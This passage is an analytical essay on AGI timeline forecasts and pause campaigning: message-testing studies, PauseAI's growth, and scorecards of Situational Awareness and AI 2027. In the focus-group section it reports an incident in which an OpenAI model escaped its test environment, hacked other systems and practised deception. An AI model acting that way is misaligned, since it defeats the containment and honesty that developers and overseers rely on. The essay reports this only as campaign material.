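When AGI will arrive affects the case for a pause only in the middle row. Someone who thinks learning to control AGI will take a century wants a halt no matter when AGI is due, and someone who thinks it will take a year sees little need for one. For someone in between, an immediate pause makes sense only if AGI is near, because with 30 years to go researchers could start now and leave the pause for later. Russell's point is therefore a strong reason to fund research and write rules today, but a campaigner who wants companies to stop this year must also argue that AGI is close or that control is very far away.

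Members of the community differ on whether their worry depends on AGI being near. In a 2025 forum discussion, one of them guessed that even with a hundred years to build up the research field, the chance of solving the problem might be about 25%. Another thought the field had made good progress over the previous decade for its size and would have felt mostly hopeful with a century to work, but wrote that "what really kills it" was the lack of time. The first could campaign for a pause without mentioning a date, but the second could not, because their worry was about how little time was left.

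Some campaigners still lead with how soon AGI could arrive. A 2026 forum post reused Russell's analogy of aliens due in 50 years, but gave them a 10% chance of landing that year, a figure that came from combining public forecasts on prediction sites. Its author sensibly argued that campaigners should treat the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as their deadline for a treaty, because preparing for the median date means a 50% chance of being too late.

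The objections were mostly about the forecasts. A commenter pointed out that one forecasting question counted a system as "weak AGI" if it could pass a conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam, solve some language puzzles and play an old video game. A system could do all of that without endangering anybody. The author accepted that a step was missing and added that AGI would be able to automate AI research. Another commenter had fairly long timelines and a fairly low estimate of the chance of disaster, yet still thought AI risk was among the most important things to work on. This is close to Russell's position, and someone who holds it would have just as much reason to campaign if 2026 ended without AGI.

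### How to word a guess

Advocates who do mention timing have to decide how much doubt to express. The May 2023 campaigner advised against hedging by default and preferred to put caveats in footnotes or save them for questions.

Two forum members argued about the same choice. One thought that the public simplifies what it hears. Listeners drop the "probably" from "probably near", and a more careful phrase may leave them believing that AGI is not near. This person concluded that a speaker who can get only one idea across should say "AGI is near" so long as there is a serious chance that it is. The other preferred "a substantial probability that AGI happens in the next 10 years". This person agreed that some listeners would miss the difference, but argued that those who notice it are the most important to persuade, and that a speaker who claims to know the date sounds dishonest to them.

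Experiments reported in China in 2024 suggest that hedging makes a warning less alarming. In seven studies, people who read about the probability that AI would cause unemployment felt less threatened by AI than people who read about the factors behind such unemployment. They also judged unemployment less likely, and the effect appeared mainly among those who were comfortable with ambiguous information. The studies concerned jobs, not AGI, and did not test how a failed confident forecast affects a speaker's reputation, which was the concern of the person who wanted to state the probability.

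PauseAI handles the problem more simply, with a flyer that gives no date for dangerously powerful AI. In it, PauseAI answers the objection that such AI "will not be created for a very long time" with "Let's hope so - predicting the future is hard!" It then describes how surprising recent progress has been, and elsewhere in the flyer it calls controlling AI an unsolved problem. This case would hold even if dangerously powerful AI were not built in the next ten years. PauseAI still includes "Urgency" among the basics in its reading for volunteers.

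### What happened when researchers tested the messages

Only one of the experiments here varied the predicted arrival date of AI while keeping the rest of the message the same. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and told a control group nothing. According to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three messages made people more worried about unemployment than the control group was, but did not change their opinions on policy.

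In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". That may be partly because a date of 2026 was not news to many of them, since the median adult in Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* already expected AGI within two years.

The summary does not give the size of the effects. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. Smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment was also about work, whereas campaigns for a pause warn of losing control or of extinction, and a date might matter more when the harm is death. But this evidence suggests that giving a date 30 years earlier would not win a campaign many new supporters.

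Other researchers have tested messages without varying the date. Their results mostly concern what to talk about:

- **Theme.** Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and find exponential growth hard to imagine, so that a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them.
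- **Emotion.** In a study of 1,200 Americans, frightening messages raised people's sense of the risk most, and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages did more for support for regulation in general, partly because they made people think that regulation would work.
- **Messenger.** Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm ran with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script.

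The focus group results are most useful to campaigners who quote company leaders. In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophic risks were plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems and practised deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

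It published no sample sizes or scores. It had also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a chief executive's prediction is the most persuasive message for a campaign. The participants also supported six specific policies, such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Neither a pause nor a ban was among the six, so this does not show that people would support stopping AI for the sake of their jobs.

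Campaigners can fairly safely conclude that concrete harms persuade people more than forecasts do. It is less clear how to turn concern about those harms into support for a pause. Someone angry about lost jobs may want retraining or higher taxes on AI companies, and would have no reason to care whether researchers can control superintelligence.

### What made the campaigns grow

By the autumn of 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 31,810 signatures on the pause letter and 134,015 on the superintelligence statement. These totals don't show that leaving out the date helped, because the statement launched two and a half years after the letter, and in that time hundreds of millions of people began to use AI. The statement also asked for a ban on something that did not yet exist, which is easier to sign than a call to halt work already under way.

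PauseAI has grown from one man into a federation with groups in more than 15 countries. Its leaders wrote in a June 2026 funding appeal that it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and that about 200 people applied to volunteer each month. The French chapter had more than a hundred paying members, and the German one had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. The largest protest, a march in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. These numbers are respectable for the money spent, but tiny compared with the millions who read *AI 2027*.

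It is hard to tell whether this growth came from product releases or from warnings. PauseAI started two months after both GPT-4 and the pause letter came out, in the same month that scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. It protested at the AI summits in Britain, Seoul and France. In June 2025 it held what it called its "biggest protest yet", over what it said were Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments. When Anthropic released its Mythos model in 2026, PauseAI sent its volunteers an emergency briefing for the first time, and many found it useful for explaining the news to others. But its leaders did not report how many members joined before and after the release. They admitted that they had no participation figures for any activity until their first email campaign of 2026.

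The closest thing to a measurement is internet search data. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager who had been confiding in a chatbot. People who search for regulation would not necessarily join a march, and this is only one case. Still, the most visible rise in public interest followed a specific harm, as the focus groups would suggest.

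PauseAI has adjusted its message accordingly. In 2026 its chapters ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with jobs and moves on to catastrophe. PauseAI organised the London march with groups that campaign against AI's present harms, and it says that people who came because of those harms ended the day supporting a pause.

Support of this kind also has to reach politicians. ControlAI and MIRI brief them directly on the danger, but a politician who believes a briefing may still do nothing. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, a member of the European Parliament told campaigners she agreed with them and asked for more public support.

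## What happens to credibility when the dates are checked?

A movement that wins support by saying AGI is near can lose that support if AGI does not come. In June 2023, shortly after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement on extinction, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had been "too successful too soon". The member thought AI able to cause extinction was probably more than ten years away, perhaps more than 20 or 30, but noticed that colleagues outside the field were getting the impression that it was close. The member imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought benefits and some ordinary harms but no extinction, and the politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning looked silly. Those politicians would then be harder to persuade a second time, just as the most dangerous period was beginning.

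The member advised people to say plainly that nobody knows the date, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms such as bias, because those researchers were likely to look right in five years.

Readers who replied disagreed about how the public would react if AGI came late. One thought that even if AGI was 20 or 30 years off, AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. The post's author called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected impressive products to make AI look harmless, so that opponents would say the doomers had slowed down something wonderful. A third thought AI would cause enough visible harm along the way to keep people worried.

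The second reader's prediction fits late 2025 fairly well, and the other two fit 2026 better. But AI has advanced quickly since 2023, so the case that worried the post's author, a decade without a catastrophe or AGI, remains untested.

Some commentators thought the warnings had already lost credibility. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, moderating a panel, said people were starting to discount them because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A forum writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had failed, and received none that qualified. The pause letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's article in TIME gave no dates. Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years for smarter-than-human AI cannot be proved wrong before 2043. The writer thought many accusers had misread a call for regulation as a prediction of disaster.

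Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, so the search was not thorough. It missed the campaigner who had written in May 2023 that perhaps only months remained. Yudkowsky escapes the accusation because he refuses to name a year, but this also means his listeners can't check him. Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team gave years and figures, so other people have been able to grade their predictions.

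### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner's main forecast, that AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, can't be checked for another year. Jamie Harris's *How Did Leopold Do* (March 2026) graded the predictions that people could already check. Harris had Anthropic's Claude do most of the analysis, then asked Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. Both models were judging a forecast about the success of the companies that made them, which is a reason to rely more on the figures than on the grades. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), published a few months later by another forum writer, rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and two as open, and leaves two more for later.

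The predictions on track concern spending on data centres, the pace of scaling and the growth of abilities. An audit in June 2025 had already checked each source of growth separately and found that most of Aschenbrenner's estimates held up. Computing power was the easier part to check. The auditor also counted savings that researchers claimed for new training methods, and a reader objected that few such claims prove true in a large training run. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also rates the extrapolation of effective compute highly.

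Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. Harris's best figure in March was $60 billion, and one reader thought an error of less than a factor of two was not bad. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September. Aschenbrenner's forecast was therefore about right for the two companies combined, but too early if he meant a single company.

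Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting open models, which anybody can download, to fall behind as companies guarded their methods. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leading American ones. This matters more than the revenue figure because his plan needed a long American lead, which he thought better security would protect. One reader of Harris's scorecard pointed out that Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, which may be cheaper than theft. The same reader saw no sign of the arms race Aschenbrenner had predicted. Chinese chipmakers were years behind, and nobody had reported a state-sponsored theft of a leading model.

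Harris then added a section on China. A reply written by Claude argued that Chinese companies looked much more competitive than in 2024, which partly supports Aschenbrenner. However, the reply also argued that the Chinese government was not pushing them to build at the largest scale, and was even hindering them by delaying imports of Nvidia chips to help Huawei. Another reader doubted that outsiders should expect to know about espionage yet, since successful spies leave little evidence. Aschenbrenner predicted a government takeover of AGI research in 2027 or 2028, so that prediction remains open in the scorecards.

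### The flaw in AI 2027's model

Critics examined AI 2027 sooner and more closely. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) analyzed the computer model behind the timelines forecast. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI. The model is only about 300 lines long, and most of the critique concerned its "superexponential" version, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

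Some arithmetic shows why that assumption matters so much. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months:

- Ten doublings, from 15-minute tasks to about six weeks of work, take 29 months.
- Twenty doublings take 40 months, although the final horizon is a thousand times longer.
- No number of doublings takes as long as 45 months, so every horizon, however long, arrives before then.

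When the forecast assumes that progress will speed up, the starting point hardly matters. If the best models of early 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, the predicted date for a superhuman coder would have been about ten months later. With a constant doubling time, the same change would have delayed it by nearly four years. Readers discussing titotal's critique treated this small effect of the starting point as one of its main findings. The forecast of early superhuman coders depended mostly on the assumption that progress would speed up, and titotal found the arguments for that assumption weak.

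The AI 2027 team agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical run of the model, withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, and accepted that one benchmark might not belong in the model. Lifland had already published a revised version on 8 June, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied. In July Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to the corrections to the model and a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down.

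Kokotajlo explained that the date came from his own median, not from the published model. He had based the median on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. The published version served mostly as a check. A member of the team estimated that it had received about 5% of the effort that went into the story, and that almost none of the story's reviewers had read it. This makes titotal's critique less damaging to the story, but the story also looks less rigorous. The website describes AI 2027 as "research-backed", and one commenter said that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the plot.

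In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but thought it demanded too close a fit to past data and should have left "bad" out of its title. A second reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, accepts many of the flaws and defends using such models anyway. titotal's main fear was that people would base life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and one reader asked which less shoddy model to use instead. The question is fair, because people choosing a career or saving for a pension have to assume something about the next twenty years, but they could give some weight to both early and late dates without using the AI 2027 model.

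### Where events ran behind and ahead

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, compared how far each quantity had moved in reality with how far it had moved in the story. It concluded that events were running at about 65% of the story's pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the story. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category instead and reported the lower figure.

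| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annual revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

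The worst result was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. This was a serious complaint, since the whole plot depends on uplift. The forecasters put the shortfall partly down to their starting point, because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

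The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, raised the pace to 70–90% and marked down the story's account of mid-2026. In the story, China merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power, and OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Neither had clearly happened, and the update questioned whether real companies were secure even against their own AI agents. It listed the forecast of how much the public would care about AI as the biggest error, though it said the survey chosen to measure this may have been a poor one.

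Three months later, the uplift result reversed. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put real progress on this measure five months ahead of the story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

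In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubted that AI deserved so much of the credit. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled this out as a cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company should rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Answers to a similar question at OpenAI implied a gain of about 1.3 times. He also argued that the evidence covered only AI research, and that progress in other fields might depend on data that nobody can collect quickly.

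Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers in 2026 could see who had made the estimate and how, which the critics of 2019 could not. But like those critics, they had to judge how urgent the danger was from evidence that only a few people had seen.

### The revisions and the people who used them

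Kokotajlo moved his published AGI forecasts to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its later updates.

| When he gave the forecast | What he forecast | His median |
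|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces a company's software engineers | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's AI researchers | 2027 |

In November 2026 he and his co-authors also gave AGI itself a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

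Kokotajlo's longer record does not support reading the 2025 revisions as a sign that AGI is always just around the corner. His median forecast was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year, and it first moved later in February 2025. Over eight years it moved earlier by decades, then later by about three years, then earlier again by most of that amount within months.

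In the winter of 2025–26, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar articles. The AI Futures Project replied that some of the articles implied it had once been confident about 2027, and that they exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with a new median. Some also presented Lifland's later dates as Kokotajlo's. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

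Officials used the moment too, though they were reacting mainly to GPT-5. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan declared the doomers wrong in August 2025, and the MIT Technology Review article that Obsolete excerpts described the AI safety community as "on the back foot". It also noted growing talk of an AI investment bubble. Several people in the community feared that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's new AI safety law, would suffer as the mood changed. OpenAI's critics lost credibility when GPT-5 disappointed, even though OpenAI had largely set the expectations by overselling the model. Sam Altman had said it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject.

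The results of 2026 undid most of the argument. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its dates forward by about a year and a half because AI was improving at programming faster than expected. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026, which he had given only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

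Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, but Todd thought anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. This supports the community's habit of taking those leaders' dates seriously. It also slightly supports Krishnan's complaint, since the dates were too early. It does not support his claim that events had "proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI, which he based on one disappointing release.

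The danger to credibility in late 2026 is overreacting in the other direction. The full title of the AI Futures Project's November update ends with the claim that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the shorter timelines were a move in the right direction. But he put the chance of AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He added that when progress accelerates, small changes in the rate produce large changes in the date, which may explain why careful people moved their medians by years within months.

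### What one outcome can show

If 2028 begins without AGI, how much credibility the people who warned of 2027 should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a sceptic gave it 2%, and a reader trusted the two equally. The forecaster had then given an 80% chance to what happened and the sceptic 98%, so the reader's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%.

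| Forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Trust in the forecaster if it doesn't arrive | Trust in the forecaster if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

If 2027 passes quietly, someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by then should lose little credibility, while someone who gave it 90% should lose nearly all of it. AI 2027 started near the 20% end, since Scott Alexander had told Astral Codex Ten readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Articles that implied the team was confident made its forecast look closer to 90%. The team's own forecast of November 2026 moved it to roughly between the two, so it has more credibility to lose than when AI 2027 came out.

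Since August 2026 their forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. That makes sense for people who are asking for a slowdown, but a serious pause in 2027 would make the forecast impossible to check. Similarly, computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000 because programmers had spent years fixing the millennium bug, and many people concluded that the fear had been silly.

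A single date is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a 20% chance each, about twenty should happen, and a listener can count them. How AI 2027 did on revenue and benchmark scores is therefore better evidence than the year in its title.

### Ways to protect a forecaster's reputation

The AI Futures Project now publishes probabilities for a range of dates. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI able to replace a company's software engineers would arrive by January 2027, and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070. Kokotajlo will look badly wrong if no such AI exists by the spring of 2030, but Lifland won't until about forty years later. A wider forecast better protects its author's reputation, but it is less useful to listeners and makes mistakes harder to catch. Journalists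 also misread the published forecasts, and one reader of the project's clarification suggested a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase, such as "likely", stands for a set range of probabilities.

Companies rarely say how uncertain their AGI forecasts are. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines one such forecast, which Redwood expected to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. Redwood could not tell what probability Anthropic had in mind, and without one nobody can say how wrong the company would be if the forecast failed.

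Bets require precise terms, which can be hard to agree on. An essayist gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader on Astral Codex Ten offered to bet on it, provided that knowledge work was clearly defined and the count included any new jobs created by 2030. The essayist expected the jobs to disappear several years after such an AI was invented, so a bet on employment would test how quickly companies adopt AI as well as whether it exists. A well-known forecaster also has little to lose from a small bet compared with a lost reputation.

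Sceptics should face the same checks. In *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic imagined gloating at Christmas 2027. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the whole team also expected AGI later than 2027, and asked by what date the sceptic thought a superhuman coder was 50% likely. Without that date, the sceptic could gloat in 2027 and never have to admit a mistake later.

In the summer of 2025, a LessWrong member proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that the community agree in advance to stop and reconsider its focus on doom if January 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today". The member compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. The member argued that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, which exhausts them if no solution is in sight. The member also suspected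 that some of the alarm came from personal distress, but admitted that this would be hard to prove or disprove.

The main objection came from a reader who said that most people with short timelines expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037, so roughly 80% of the recorded predictions implied that 2028 would pass without it. Somebody with a median forecast of 2031 would reasonably enter 2028 thinking that only a few years were left.

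The member saw a second problem. If AI 2027 failed to come true, its supporters could say that the warning had changed the outcome. The member therefore wanted people to write down beforehand what they would expect to see if the warning had worked and what they would expect if it had been mistaken. The two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* similarly states in advance which evidence would change each verdict. This is more useful than a single date for reconsidering, because a forecast can begin to fail long before its deadline.

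By December 2026 the situation no longer felt as it did in the summer of 2025, so the community is unlikely to have to stop in 2028 on the terms the member set. Mowshowitz suggested a safeguard that does not depend on who is right about the year. He thought a plan was bad if it relied on the crucial events coming after 2027, or if it had no fallback in case they did. A politician who backs measures that would still make sense in 2035 has much less to explain if nothing happens in 2027.
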